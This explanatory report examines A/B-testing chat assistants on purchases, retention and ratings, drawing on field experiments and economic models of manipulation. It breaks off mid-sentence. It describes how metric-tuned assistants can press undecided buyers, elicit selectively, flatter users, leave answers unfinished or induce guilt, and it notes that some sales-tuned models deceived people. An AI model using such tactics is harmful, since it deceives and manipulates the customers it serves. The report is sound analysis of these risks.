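# Tuning conversational assistants on purchases and other business outcomes: risks and safeguards

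## What it means to tune an assistant on purchases

Tuning a conversational assistant on business outcomes means changing how it replies, observing what its users then do, and keeping the changes after which they buy more or come back more often. These assistants are chat programs built on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Shops put them on their websites to answer questions about products, while other companies sell the conversation itself, as general help or emotional support. Online businesses were testing page layouts and search results on live customers long before such programs existed, but tuning an assistant tests what the company tells customers who ask it questions.

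A hypothetical online furniture shop has 100,000 visitors a month and an average order of $600. Of those visitors, 2.2% buy something, and 8% open the chat window to ask whether a sofa will fit through a narrow door or how the fabric stands up to a cat. These proportions are realistic. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales assistant called Javo on 100 live websites, ten of them furniture and home décor shops with average orders above $500. The trial plan assumed that 2.2% of visitors across all the sites would buy, and about 8% of the visitors who could use Javo did so. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed, so the trial is a better guide to method than to how much such assistants sell.

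### Once round the loop

The shop starts with a policy, which is everything that determines how the assistant replies. It includes the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the system prompt (standing instructions that the shop writes and visitors normally do not see), the tools, such as a catalogue search, and the settings. Changing any of these makes a new policy, and a few lines of instruction can be enough to alter the assistant's behaviour. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a small pilot in which one model answered the same five invented shoppers twice, once under instructions for a general assistant and once under instructions for a responsible sales representative. The model proposed a concrete next step to two of the five shoppers under the assistant instructions and to all five under the sales instructions. Under each set of instructions, it made a clear and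 correct choice of product for three of the five. Five cases are too few to support a general rule, but they show the kind of change a shop might want to try.

The policy now in use is called the incumbent. The furniture shop runs it for a month and logs every conversation, along with every order and an identifier for the visitor who placed it. Someone then reads the logs, or has another language model read them, and notices that many visitors ask about two or three sofas, receive a fair comparison, say thank you and leave. An employee proposes adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to recommend one sofa after two questions and offer to put it in the basket.

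Nobody at the shop knows whether the new prompt will sell more sofas, so the shop runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns live users to different versions and compares their outcomes. Each version is called an arm. For the next month, half of the visitors get the current prompt and half get the new one. The shop chooses revenue per visitor as its primary metric, the outcome it hopes to raise. This is the revenue from an arm divided by all the visitors in it, including those who never open the chat.

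Suppose the 50,000 visitors assigned to the incumbent place 1,100 orders and the 50,000 assigned to the new prompt place 1,155. At $600 an order, revenue per visitor is 5% higher with the new prompt, at $13.86 instead of $13.20. Only about 4,000 people in each group used the chat. If 8% of them bought under the incumbent, the 55 extra orders mean that purchases among chat users rose by about 17%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in four, so careful companies run a statistical test before acting on such a result. If the shop accepts the result, the new prompt becomes the incumbent, the shop collects new logs, and the cycle repeats with another proposal. After a year of monthly rounds, the assistant may behave in ways that nobody at the shop would have chosen all at once, because each change only had to beat the version before it.

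Slingshot AI, a company that offers a mental-health support chatbot called Ash, runs the whole loop on real users. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight rounds of it:

- Ash talks to users under the current system prompt, and the company collects thousands of conversations.
- Software agents, themselves built on language models, write and run code to find out what goes wrong in those conversations, and draft revised prompts.
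- After a clinical review, one to three of the drafts go into an A/B test against the incumbent for about 48 hours.
- The company drops any draft that does worse on separate checks for safety and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.
- Of the drafts that remain, it keeps the one with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the day after first use. If none shows a gain, the incumbent stays.

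Seven of the eight rounds produced a new winner, and in the third the incumbent won. The procedure for Ash is the same as the furniture shop's, except for the primary metric.

### Why the company assigns visitors at random

Walmart reported earlier in 2026 that users of its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites this figure among the promising signs for retailers. On its own, the figure cannot show that Sparky caused any of the extra spending. Someone furnishing a whole flat has more to ask than someone who wants a lampshade, and would spend more even without an assistant. Comparing spending from one month to the next is no more reliable, because a sale or a rival's price rise may affect only one of the months.

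Random assignment deals with both difficulties. When chance alone decides who gets which version, both groups contain nearly the same mix of people furnishing flats and people buying lampshades, and both shop during the same sale. The policy is then the only systematic difference between them, so if their sales differ by more than chance would explain, the policy caused the difference.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven field experiments run at a large cross-border retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Prices and other inputs were the same in both groups. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Customers in the comparison group had no live help before buying, so the difference between two versions of the same chatbot would probably be smaller. One of the researchers worked for the platform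 and two were its consultants.

In the Javo trial, as Tannenbaum describes it, a fixed formula used each visitor's identifier to assign them to an arm, so returning visitors always saw the same version. Otherwise somebody could chat with one assistant on Monday and buy under another on Saturday, and the sale would count for the wrong arm. The main measure included every visitor, which also kept the comparison fair. If the furniture shop looked only at people who opened the chat, and one version had a more insistent greeting, that version would draw in more idle browsers and the two groups would no longer be alike.

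Random assignment does not show how the assistant produced the extra sales. Fang and colleagues think their chatbot may have given shoppers better information, made the products sound more attractive, or both, and their data do not separate the two. Product returns did not rise and customer ratings did not fall, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Purchases compared with ratings

Makers of general-purpose assistants have relied heavily on human ratings. They show people two replies to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. The furniture shop could do the same with its sofa advice. Ratings arrive quickly and apply to a particular reply, so the developer knows which wording people preferred. But collecting them takes money or patience, and a reply that raters like may not lead to a sale.

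A language model can score an assistant's replies in place of a rater. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes an assistant on the Chinese shopping site Taobao that handles more than 100,000 queries a day. Its developers trained it on a second model's scores for the quality of its replies. In a 14-day live A/B test, the share of effective assistance rose by 1.39 percentage points and the satisfaction rate by 2.33. The developers did not train the assistant on purchases, but they still used results from live users to judge whether the change had worked.

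Quality scores can have little relation to sales. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 60 sales conversations, held by human agents at a Chinese matchmaking service, on seven qualities. Skill at drawing out what the customer needed had a correlation of 0.37 with whether the customer paid, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For remembering what the customer had said earlier, the correlation was 0.02. The sample is small, but these results give a company little reason to expect more sales from tuning its assistant to remember better.

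Purchases are an attractive target because the firm depends on them for revenue and its order system already records them, so no survey or rater is needed. Convenience also guided the choice of retention as the target for Ash. The app logs return visits automatically, whereas measuring whether users were getting better would have required symptom questionnaires, which many people stop answering. Zhu and colleagues also argue that more engagement with Ash is associated with greater improvement in symptoms, and that retention is therefore an adequate substitute for measuring symptoms directly.

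Purchases, though, are a poor guide to writing better replies. They often come well after the conversation, and they can be reversed. A visitor may ask about a sofa on Monday, buy it on Saturday and return it two weeks later. The Javo trial kept deducting refunds and cancellations for 30 days after it closed. Purchases are also rare. In the records from which Chen and colleagues drew their sample, 319 of 59,316 conversations led to a verified payment, roughly one in 186. Finally, a purchase is an outcome of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which replies helped. When a chat of twelve replies ends in an order, the customer may have bought because of the answer about the door width, the offer of free delivery, or something outside the chat.

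Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, a collaboration with the Chinese retailer JD.com. They note that a purchase shows whether the interaction succeeded, but that the reasons appear in the customer's remarks along the way. Their method uses both. It trains the assistant to rank the product the customer eventually bought near the top of its suggestions, and it mines the chat for complaints and corrections, such as a customer pointing out that a suggestion breaks a requirement already given. They evaluated the method on past logs and not in a live test, so how much more a shop would sell with it is still unknown.

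### What a purchase stands in for

Purchases are also a proxy, something measured in place of what one cares about. For the furniture shop's owners, this month's revenue stands in for whether the business will still have customers in five years. For anyone concerned with the customers, it stands in for user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own informed judgement rather than what they click or buy.

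Some of the 55 extra orders may have come from people who were struggling to choose among forty sofas and were glad of a firm recommendation. Others may have come from people who wanted to think it over and now own a sofa that is slightly too big. Sales figures don't distinguish between these orders unless the buyer asks for a refund, and many people keep a sofa they regret because returning it is a nuisance. Tannenbaum, who sells such assistants, acknowledges that the aims of buyer and seller often coincide when the product fits but can diverge when it does not, and that a recommendation designed to maximise orders may mislead the buyer.

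According to the usual wording of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The furniture shop's sales may be a fair sign of how well its assistant serves customers until someone tunes the assistant to raise sales, and a much worse sign afterwards.

### Who does this at the end of 2026

Retailers have gone furthest. The platform that Fang and colleagues studied used generative AI in a few of its operations in 2023, more than 40 by 2024 and over 60 by 2025. Amazon says its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). Wahba reports that Home Depot extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores in August. A company that runs an assistant does not necessarily tune it on sales, and the few detailed public accounts of such tuning come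 mostly from the Chinese platforms and from vendors such as Javo's.

Customer service overlaps with retail, since the chatbot that raised sales by 16.3% was there to answer shoppers' questions. Ash is an example of a mental-health app. Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, depend on people coming back, so their makers have the same motive to tune on return visits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, a general assistant, has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom use it to compare products and decide what to buy.

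Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November, lets these assistants pay for purchases. It opened to US subscribers on the Pro plan through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user across websites and apps. The user approves the purchase and the agent completes it without seeing the card details. On 2 December the company opened the agents to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the US were getting Wallet as well. Developers of general assistants are thus beginning to observe completed purchases directly, whereas previously they lost track of users who left for a shop's website.

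Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers accept agents that buy for their users, while others, including Amazon, block them. The agents also still often fail. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Wahba, who describes that test, adds that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

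## Why more purchases can leave buyers worse off

### A buyer's surplus

Economists measure a buyer's gain from a purchase as surplus, the item's value to the buyer minus its price. Value means the most the buyer would pay if they knew everything that mattered to them about the item. Someone who pays $100 for a lamp gains $20 if it is worth $120 to them and loses $30 if it is worth $70. The shop's order system records one sale in either case. People buy based on what they believe a lamp is worth to them, and they may learn its actual worth only after living with it.

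Suppose the furniture shop tests two policies for selling this lamp, each on 1,000 visitors. Under policy A, the assistant answers questions and leaves visitors to decide. Under policy B, it also presses undecided visitors to order today. Under policy A, 50 people buy the lamp, of whom 46 gain $20 each and 4 lose $30 each. Under policy B, 60 people buy it, of whom 46 gain $20 each and 14 lose $30 each. Under both policies, half of the buyers with a loss return the lamp and recover the full amount.

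| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 50 | 60 |
| Buyers who gain $20 | 46 | 46 |
| Buyers who lose $30 and keep the lamp | 2 | 7 |
| Buyers who return the lamp | 2 | 7 |
| Purchases minus returns | 48 | 53 |
| Total surplus | $860 | $710 |

Policy B produces about 10% more net purchases than policy A but 17% less total surplus. Satisfied buyers gain a total of $920 under each policy, but buyers who keep a lamp they regret lose $60 under A and $210 under B. Subtracting returns narrows the gap in sales but still leaves B, the worse policy for buyers, ahead. Even with a more generous returns policy, B would have more net purchases and less surplus unless every disappointed buyer sent the lamp back. The return rate, which rises from 4% under A to 12% under B, would be a better warning, though it misses buyers who keep a lamp they regret.

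Extra purchases can also be good for buyers. If only five of the ten extra customers had lost $30 and the other five had gained $20, total surplus would have risen slightly. Net purchases would have been 55 or 56 instead of 53. The shop wouldn't notice that difference, because chance alone often produces a larger one in groups of 1,000 visitors.

### Products that look better than they are

A company can arrive at something like policy B just by learning which products make a good first impression. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, an online platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0. Some bad products are "glossy", which means that something, such as good looks or delayed costs, hides their faults for a while.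 An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the example of credit cards and subscription programmes that seem attractive at first and cost more later.

The user learns about a product only by buying and using it. Bad products eventually cause trouble, though not while they are glossy, and good products never do. The user knows that glossy products exist, so they gain confidence only slowly as time passes without trouble. The platform charges the most the user will pay, which in this model equals the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good.

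When the platform knows no more than the user, it offers whatever the user thinks best and switches products after bad news. A user who gives a product a 60% chance of being good pays 0.60 for it. They gain 0.40 six times out of ten and lose 0.60 the other four, so on average they break even.

Now suppose the platform can work out from data on similar customers which products are glossy. It can then steer the user away from them. If half of all bad products are glossy, a product that the user rates at 60%, and that the platform knows is not glossy, has a 75% chance of being good. The user pays 0.60 and gains 0.15 on average. But the platform can also offer a glossy product on purpose. The user then pays 0.60 for something worthless and, because no trouble appears, becomes more confident in it, so the platform can raise the price.

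How long the gloss lasts determines which of these pays better. If it wears off quickly, users soon discover the fault and stop paying, so the platform earns more by steering them towards good products. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform and its users then both gain from the platform's better information. If the gloss lasts long enough, the platform still gains, but its users end up worse off than they would be without that information, and they lose more than the platform gains. Adding products can make this worse when there are already many and users have similar expectations of all of them, because each new product gives the platform another chance to find something glossy.

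The harmful result depends on the assumption that users draw no conclusions from what the platform chooses to show them. If they treated every unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because most people do not understand how much platforms can infer. But a customer who knows that a shop tunes its assistant on sales might be more suspicious.

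The furniture shop's monthly tests favour glossy products more than the platform in the model does. That platform avoids short-lived gloss because it would lose future sales, but a one-month test counts only that month's orders. If a sofa's cushions sag after ten weeks, the test gives the shop no reason to stop recommending it. As long as the shop keeps whichever prompt sold more, this can happen without anyone there knowing about the cushions.

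### Impulses and considered preferences

Buyers in the glossiness model are mistaken about the product, but people can also know exactly what they are getting and still make a choice they would rather not have made. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

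Their model concerns people looking at posts or videos on a platform. Each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a side that thinks ahead, called system 2. The researchers take system 2's preferences to be what the user really wants. After each item, there is a probability *p* that system 1 moves straight on to the next one. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If system 1 does not react, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 benefits from the items until it has had enough, and after each one there is a probability *q* that it still wants another. The average length of a session is then

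1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the items that system 2 wanted, and the second counts those the user goes through afterwards, out of impulse.

Suppose each wanted item brings a benefit of 3 and every item takes time worth 1. If *q* is 0.5, system 2 wants two items on average. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user sees only those two, for a net benefit of 4. When *p* is 0.5, the average session grows to three items and the net benefit falls to 3. When *p* is 0.75, the average is five items and the net benefit is 1. At 0.8, it is six items and the net benefit is zero. Beyond this point system 2 expects to lose by opening the app at all, so the user quits, and the company's usage falls to zero after rising steadily.

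The company could also have reached five items per session by offering things that system 2 wanted more of. With *q* at 0.8 and no moreishness, the average session is still five items, but the benefit is 10. An A/B test on session length would show no difference between the two policies, even though users benefit ten times as much from one of them. This problem arises even though the company in the model only wants its users to be happy, because it takes their behaviour as evidence of what they like.

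Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising session length nearly maximises the user's benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. When this fails, the content that maximises session length may be more moreish, or it may keep people longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant can do the same by spreading a simple answer over six messages.

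In this model, system 2 decides whether to open the app. Next-day retention, the metric used for the mental-health chatbot Ash, is therefore a better sign of user welfare than the length of a chat. It is still crude, since a user who expects a benefit of 1 comes back just as reliably as one who expects 4. The model also leaves out how past use can change what a person gets from using something again, which is part of what makes things addictive.

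The model does not cover purchases, but impulse buying has a similar structure. If an assistant offers a matching lamp just as the customer has settled on a sofa, with the card details already filled in, the customer has little time to use system 2 before buying. The customer can reconsider when the lamp arrives, but returning it then means repacking it and taking it to the post office.

### Noise and persuasion

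One problem with selecting policies on purchases is that purchases are a noisy proxy for how much buyers benefit. Suppose the furniture shop tests ten prompts, none of which pressures visitors. Some of them help visitors find a sofa that suits them better, which raises both sales and surplus. Sales also vary by luck, for instance when a few people furnishing hotels happen to be assigned the same prompt. The best-selling prompt is probably one of the more helpful ones, but the shop will tend to overestimate how helpful it is. If helpfulness and luck contribute equally to the differences in sales between prompts, a prompt that sells 10% more than average owes about half of that lead to helpfulness. Buyers still gain on average, but less than the shop would infer from its sales, and a larger test reduces the error.

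A prompt that persuades people causes a different kind of failure. Policy B changed how many people bought the lamp, but not the lamp itself, its price, or what it was worth to anyone. A larger test does not help, because policy B really does sell more lamps and the test only makes the shop more certain of that. Trying more prompts makes the problem worse, because it increases the chance that one of them raises sales by persuading people in this way.

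Honest information also changes decisions. A customer may buy a sofa because they learn that it will fit through the door. The assistant helps when it brings the customer's estimate of the sofa closer to its real value to them. Doing this consistently will lead some customers not to buy, so a prompt that has the assistant say when a sofa will not fit loses orders that a vaguer prompt would have won. If the shop judges prompts on sales alone, it rewards the assistant for easing customers' excessive doubts but penalises it for correcting unrealistic hopes.

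StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, tested and adopted a change that influenced the buying decision. Until August 2015 it showed prices with all fees included. Then, for about ten days, it showed half of its US visitors prices without the fees, which came to about 15%, and added them only at checkout. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results from several million people and found that visitors who saw the fees late were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more. After the experiment, StubHub showed fees only at checkout across the whole site.

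The tickets and total prices were the same in both groups, and anyone could leave at checkout or go back and choose again. At least 28% of the increase in revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets. Some of the extra money bought better seats, so buyers lost less than they overspent. But many bought tickets they would have passed over if they had seen the full price from the start.

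A chat assistant can influence a decision in more ways than a price display can. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines one that involves no false statements. A platform that profits from a particular product can have its assistant ask customers about the feature in which that product excels, but not about a feature they care about more. Customers answer truthfully, and the assistant recommends whatever best fits their answers. The study uses simulated shoppers, so it shows that this is possible but not how much real customers lose. Some models tuned to sell have also deceived people outright.

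### The case for trusting purchases

A company has good reasons not to second-guess its customers. Someone spending $600 on a sofa has more reason to think carefully than someone giving a free rating. The buyer also knows the room, any pets and the household budget, while an outsider who calls the purchase a mistake is mostly guessing. For this reason, economists have traditionally assumed that purchases reveal preferences. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) accepts this for simple cases. If a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the choice shows a legitimate preference that the ice cream parlour should cater to. *Be Happy*, a review of behavioural economics in public policy, describes a further objection from critics of the field. If people's choices are as biased as behavioural economists believe, it is hard to see how anyone could identify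 the "true" preferences underneath.

This defence works only if preferences stay the same when irrelevant features of the situation change. *Debiasing or regularisation?* lists this assumption among the foundations of traditional welfare economics. A test of two prompts gives reason to doubt it. In the lamp example, about ten people in every thousand buy under policy B but would not have bought under policy A, and there is no obvious reason to count the purchase as their real preference and ignore the refusal. The purchase deserves more trust if policy B told them something useful that they did not know, but not if it only pressed them to buy. Purchases are therefore better evidence of which lamp people prefer under a given policy than of which policy serves them better.

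Buyers can end up worse off even when the assistant is accurate. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who pay too much attention to whichever of price and quality stands out in a comparison. Suppose that, without an assistant, a buyer chooses a $700 sofa over a much plainer one. The sofa is worth $1,000 to them, so their surplus is $300. An assistant then shortlists the two sofas that suit them best: the same sofa, now $680, and a $560 sofa worth $850 to them. The buyer focuses on the price difference and takes the cheaper sofa. Their surplus falls to $290, although the assistant ranked both sofas correctly and the better one had become cheaper. In the model, some shoppers can lose in this way while consumers as a whole gain.

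Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances in which choices are poor evidence of people's interests:

- they passively accept a default;
- the decision is complex;
- they have little experience of it;
- somebody is marketing to them;
- the costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Their evidence on defaults comes from four American companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Buying a sofa comes close to meeting all five conditions if a shopping assistant puts it in the basket and the buyer last bought one ten years ago and will pay in instalments, while buying the usual coffee meets few of them.

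Another argument for tuning on purchases is that the easiest way to sell more may be to find people things they like better. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with 9 million people at Wayfair, a large online furniture retailer. Wayfair showed some customers products ranked according to their own browsing and others a standard list of bestsellers. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, report that personal rankings raised the probability of a purchase by 1.4% among people looking for dining chairs. Between 30 and 500 days after a first purchase, customers with personal rankings were also 2.2% to 3.9% more likely to have bought from the same category again. Wayfair did not earn significantly more profit from each buyer, which counts against the suspicion that it was pushing high-margin products.

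The evidence on returns is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Returns were 10% lower only for customers who bought an item the algorithm picked for them. Those customers chose to buy such an item, so the comparison is not fully random. When customers with personal rankings bought other items, they returned them at about the same rate as the bestseller group. Zuber worked at Wayfair.

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, reach a similar conclusion from another large experiment at an online retailer. They estimate that the retailer's algorithm substantially increased consumer surplus even though it gave some weight to profit. Given these results and those from the Chinese platform's chatbot, which raised sales without raising returns, a good part of the extra sales from better recommendations probably benefits buyers.

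The Wayfair findings carry over to a chat assistant only in part. The Wayfair algorithm could only change the order of the chairs, so it had few ways to sell more except by showing people chairs they wanted. An assistant that writes its own arguments has many other ways to sell more. Treating purchases as evidence of a good match also assumes that buyers can recognise one before they pay. Korganbekova and Zuber make this assumption when they put a dollar value on consumer welfare, because shoppers in their model learn a product's true worth by clicking on it. The assumption is reasonable for a chair's colour but less so for its durability.

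Finally, the risk of losing customers can discourage a shop from giving bad advice. People who regret a sofa can write an angry review and buy the next one from a rival with a more honest assistant. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the wish to keep customers may explain why the retailer they studied put so much weight on what shoppers wanted. This protects buyers only if they discover the problem, connect it with the advice and have somewhere better to go. They also have to buy often enough that their leaving noticeably reduces the shop's sales, which is more plausible for groceries than for sofas. The shop also has to count the lost business when it decides which policy to keep, and a month of sales data will not include much of it.

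Experience with StubHub's late fees only partly protected buyers. Blake and colleagues found that the effect persisted beyond the first purchase and was smaller, but still present, among experienced users. Competition did not make sites show their fees earlier either. Ticketmaster and other sites also added fees at the end, and a site that shows the full price at once looks more expensive to anyone comparing the first prices they see. Competition works better when customers can recognise the more honest seller before they buy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend helping new platforms enter the market if they can credibly commit to different data and pricing practices.

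## Choosing an outcome metric and checking what it measures

The furniture shop cannot observe user welfare directly, so it has to judge its tests by a substitute metric. The usual candidates are conversion (the share of visitors who buy), revenue per visitor after refunds, retention, ratings, and task resolution (whether the assistant settled what the customer came for). These metrics differ in how long the shop waits for a result, how much the result varies by chance, and how an assistant could raise the metric without helping customers.

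| Metric | Time to a result | Users per arm to detect a 5% change | What could raise it without helping users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Hours to days, longer for expensive goods | 85,000 | Pressing undecided visitors to order today |
| Revenue per visitor, net of refunds | A month or more, until most returns are in | 176,000 | Recommending dearer products; making returns awkward |
| Next-day retention | One day | 15,000 | Leaving answers unfinished; making users feel guilty for leaving |
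| Ratings | Minutes | Varies, and often only one customer in ten answers | Flattery; asking for a rating only after pleasant chats |
| Task resolution | Minutes for a closed chat, days to see whether the customer comes back | 4,000 | Hiding the route to a human; closing chats when customers give up |

The sample sizes come from a standard rule of thumb. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change, each arm needs about

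16 × (*s*/*m*)² / *d*²

users, where *m* is the average result per user, *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely users spread around that average) and *d* is the relative change. In the chatbot experiment that Fang and colleagues report, customers spent $1.86 on average with a standard deviation of $9.75, because 93% bought nothing and a few spent hundreds of dollars. Revenue therefore needs about twice as many users as conversion, which records only whether somebody bought. The retention figure assumes that 30% of users return the next day, and the last row assumes that the assistant closes 63% of its chats without a human.

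At the furniture shop, where 2.2% of visitors buy, detecting a 5% change in conversion would take about 285,000 visitors per arm, or nearly six months of traffic. A small company therefore has good reason to measure a more frequent event, such as a return visit or a closed chat, but these events are less closely related to what the shop or its customers want.

If the shop counts sales and refunds on the last day of a month-long test, customers will have had three weeks to return orders from the first week but almost no time to return orders from the last week. It should give customers the same number of days to return each order before counting it as a sale.

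### Sales, returns and ratings in retail experiments

Fang and colleagues measured sales and what happened after them. In most of their seven experiments, the platform randomly assigned customers to its existing process or to a version with generative AI. For advertising titles, it randomly assigned products instead. The samples ranged from about 30,000 customers to 13.7 million. The table shows the five experiments with detailed data. In it, "unclear" marks differences that chance could easily have produced.

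| Use of generative AI | Sales | Return rate | Share of good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before purchase | +16.3% | +2.1% (unclear) | +4.5% (weak evidence) |
| Interpreting search queries | +2.9% | −1.4% (unclear) | +0.3% (unclear) |
| Product descriptions | +2.1% | −3.9% | −0.4% (unclear) |
| Marketing messages to phones | +1.6% (unclear) | −11.4% | −1.7% (unclear) |
| Titles of Google advertisements | −4.5% (unclear) | no data | no data |

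The platform's own analysts evaluated the other two uses. Live translation for human agents raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%. A system for contesting chargebacks (payments that buyers reclaim through their card company) raised sellers' success rate by 15%. Each success is a dispute that a buyer lost, and some of those buyers may have been in the right.

The chatbot experiment ran for two months in 2023 and included 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two thirds got the chatbot, and the rest had no live help. The chatbot raised sales by an estimated 16.3%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 28%. Conversion rose more, by 21.7%, because the average order was slightly smaller, though the difference in order size may be due to chance. In a follow-up comparison, the chatbot did about as well as human agents, so much of the increase in sales probably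 came from customers getting any answer at all.

The return rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 3,076 customers in the experiment bought anything. The data are compatible with anything from a 9% fall in returns to a 13% rise. About 18% of the buyers in the chatbot group would not have bought without the chatbot. If the other 82% returned goods as often as buyers in the comparison group, a 13% overall rise would mean that the extra buyers returned goods about three-quarters more often than the other 82%. Ratings came from an even smaller, self-selected group of 1,008 buyers.

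Across the experiments, sales rose most among customers who had bought little on the platform before. Fang and colleagues think these customers had more trouble finding information, so they gained more from help. These customers may also be easier to persuade. Chat transcripts might have helped separate the two explanations, but the platform withheld them for privacy reasons.

### When metrics disagree

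Customer-support teams often use automation, the share of conversations that end without a human operator, to measure resolution. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested a new language-model assistant that answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. For eight days they randomly assigned customers to the new assistant or to the existing bot, which followed 20 scripted scenarios. Each arm had more than 17,500 conversations.

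| | Existing bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer came back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer came back within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Expert reviewers found an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Conversations with a rating | 10.1% | 8.8% |

A customer who gives up in frustration also counts as automated, so the first row alone proves little. The falls in repeat contacts and errors make that explanation less likely. But the gap in repeat contacts shrank from 5.2 percentage points after two days to 2.9 after five, which suggests that some customers just came back later.

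The drop in satisfaction, based on roughly 1,800 ratings in one arm and 1,600 in the other, was not statistically significant. The people who answer such surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, and customers can dislike a correct answer, such as being told they have not earned a bonus. The new assistant probably served most customers better, though there is some doubt about how they felt about it.

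That doubt grew over four weeks of regular use after the trial, when automation averaged between 84% and 88% while satisfaction stayed at about 4.1. Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers may have changed, so the lower score doesn't show that the assistant got worse. The score would still justify surveying a random sample of customers and following up with those who don't reply at first.

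### Scores computed before a live test

Because live tests are slow, companies look for ways to score replies in advance. Stoianov and colleagues also trained a version of their assistant to imitate the style of human operators. A language model that compared replies with templates of good operator answers rated this version above the eventual winner in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a clear result. The researchers had checked the model's judgments against people's. With real customers, however, the version trained to imitate operators closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the winner.

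Chen and colleagues examined the same problem with payment as the outcome. Of the 60 matchmaking conversations in their sample, 25 had led to a payment and 35 had not. Only two of the seven qualities they scored predicted payment after a correction for testing several at once. Drawing out the customer's needs had a correlation of 0.37 with payment, and pacing, the judgement of when to press ahead and when to hold back, had a correlation of 0.35. Empathy, handling of objections, product accuracy and consistency with the brand had correlations between 0.14 and 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. The weighted average of all seven had a correlation of only 0.27, lower than needs or pacing alone, because the other five scores, including memory, diluted the two that predicted payment.

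With 60 conversations, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.57, and the sample is also too small to rule out a modest link between memory and payment. In an earlier pilot with only 14 conversations, those that led to no sale had the higher average quality score, which misleadingly suggested that good conversations lose sales. An AI agent handled ten of the 14 and made no sales, while the researchers had picked most of the human conversations from completed sales. The pattern disappeared when they compared human agents only with each other.

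The main sample therefore contains no AI conversations, so a company that uses these scores to tune an assistant assumes that they work the same way for AI. It also assumes that better pacing causes sales, but Chen and colleagues point out that a customer who already wants to buy makes the agent's pacing look good.

Payment was a doubtful standard for conversation quality. The customers were parents seeking partners for their adult children, and some were elderly and bought on impulse late at night. In a set of successful conversations that the platform used as examples for its agents to follow, 43% mentioned a refund. A quality score that predicted payment perfectly would have given the highest rating to many of those that mentioned refunds.

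Meta has tested a predictor on a larger scale, using engagement as the outcome. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A candidate version of the assistant replies to 4,832 fixed examples from past conversations. A classifier (a model trained to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) then scores each reply by how likely it is to bring the user back within six hours. The final step compares the candidate's average score with the control version's and uses this comparison, along with other information about the two versions, to predict whether engagement will rise or fall in a seven-day live test.

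Li and colleagues break the prediction into three alignments, each of which can fail:

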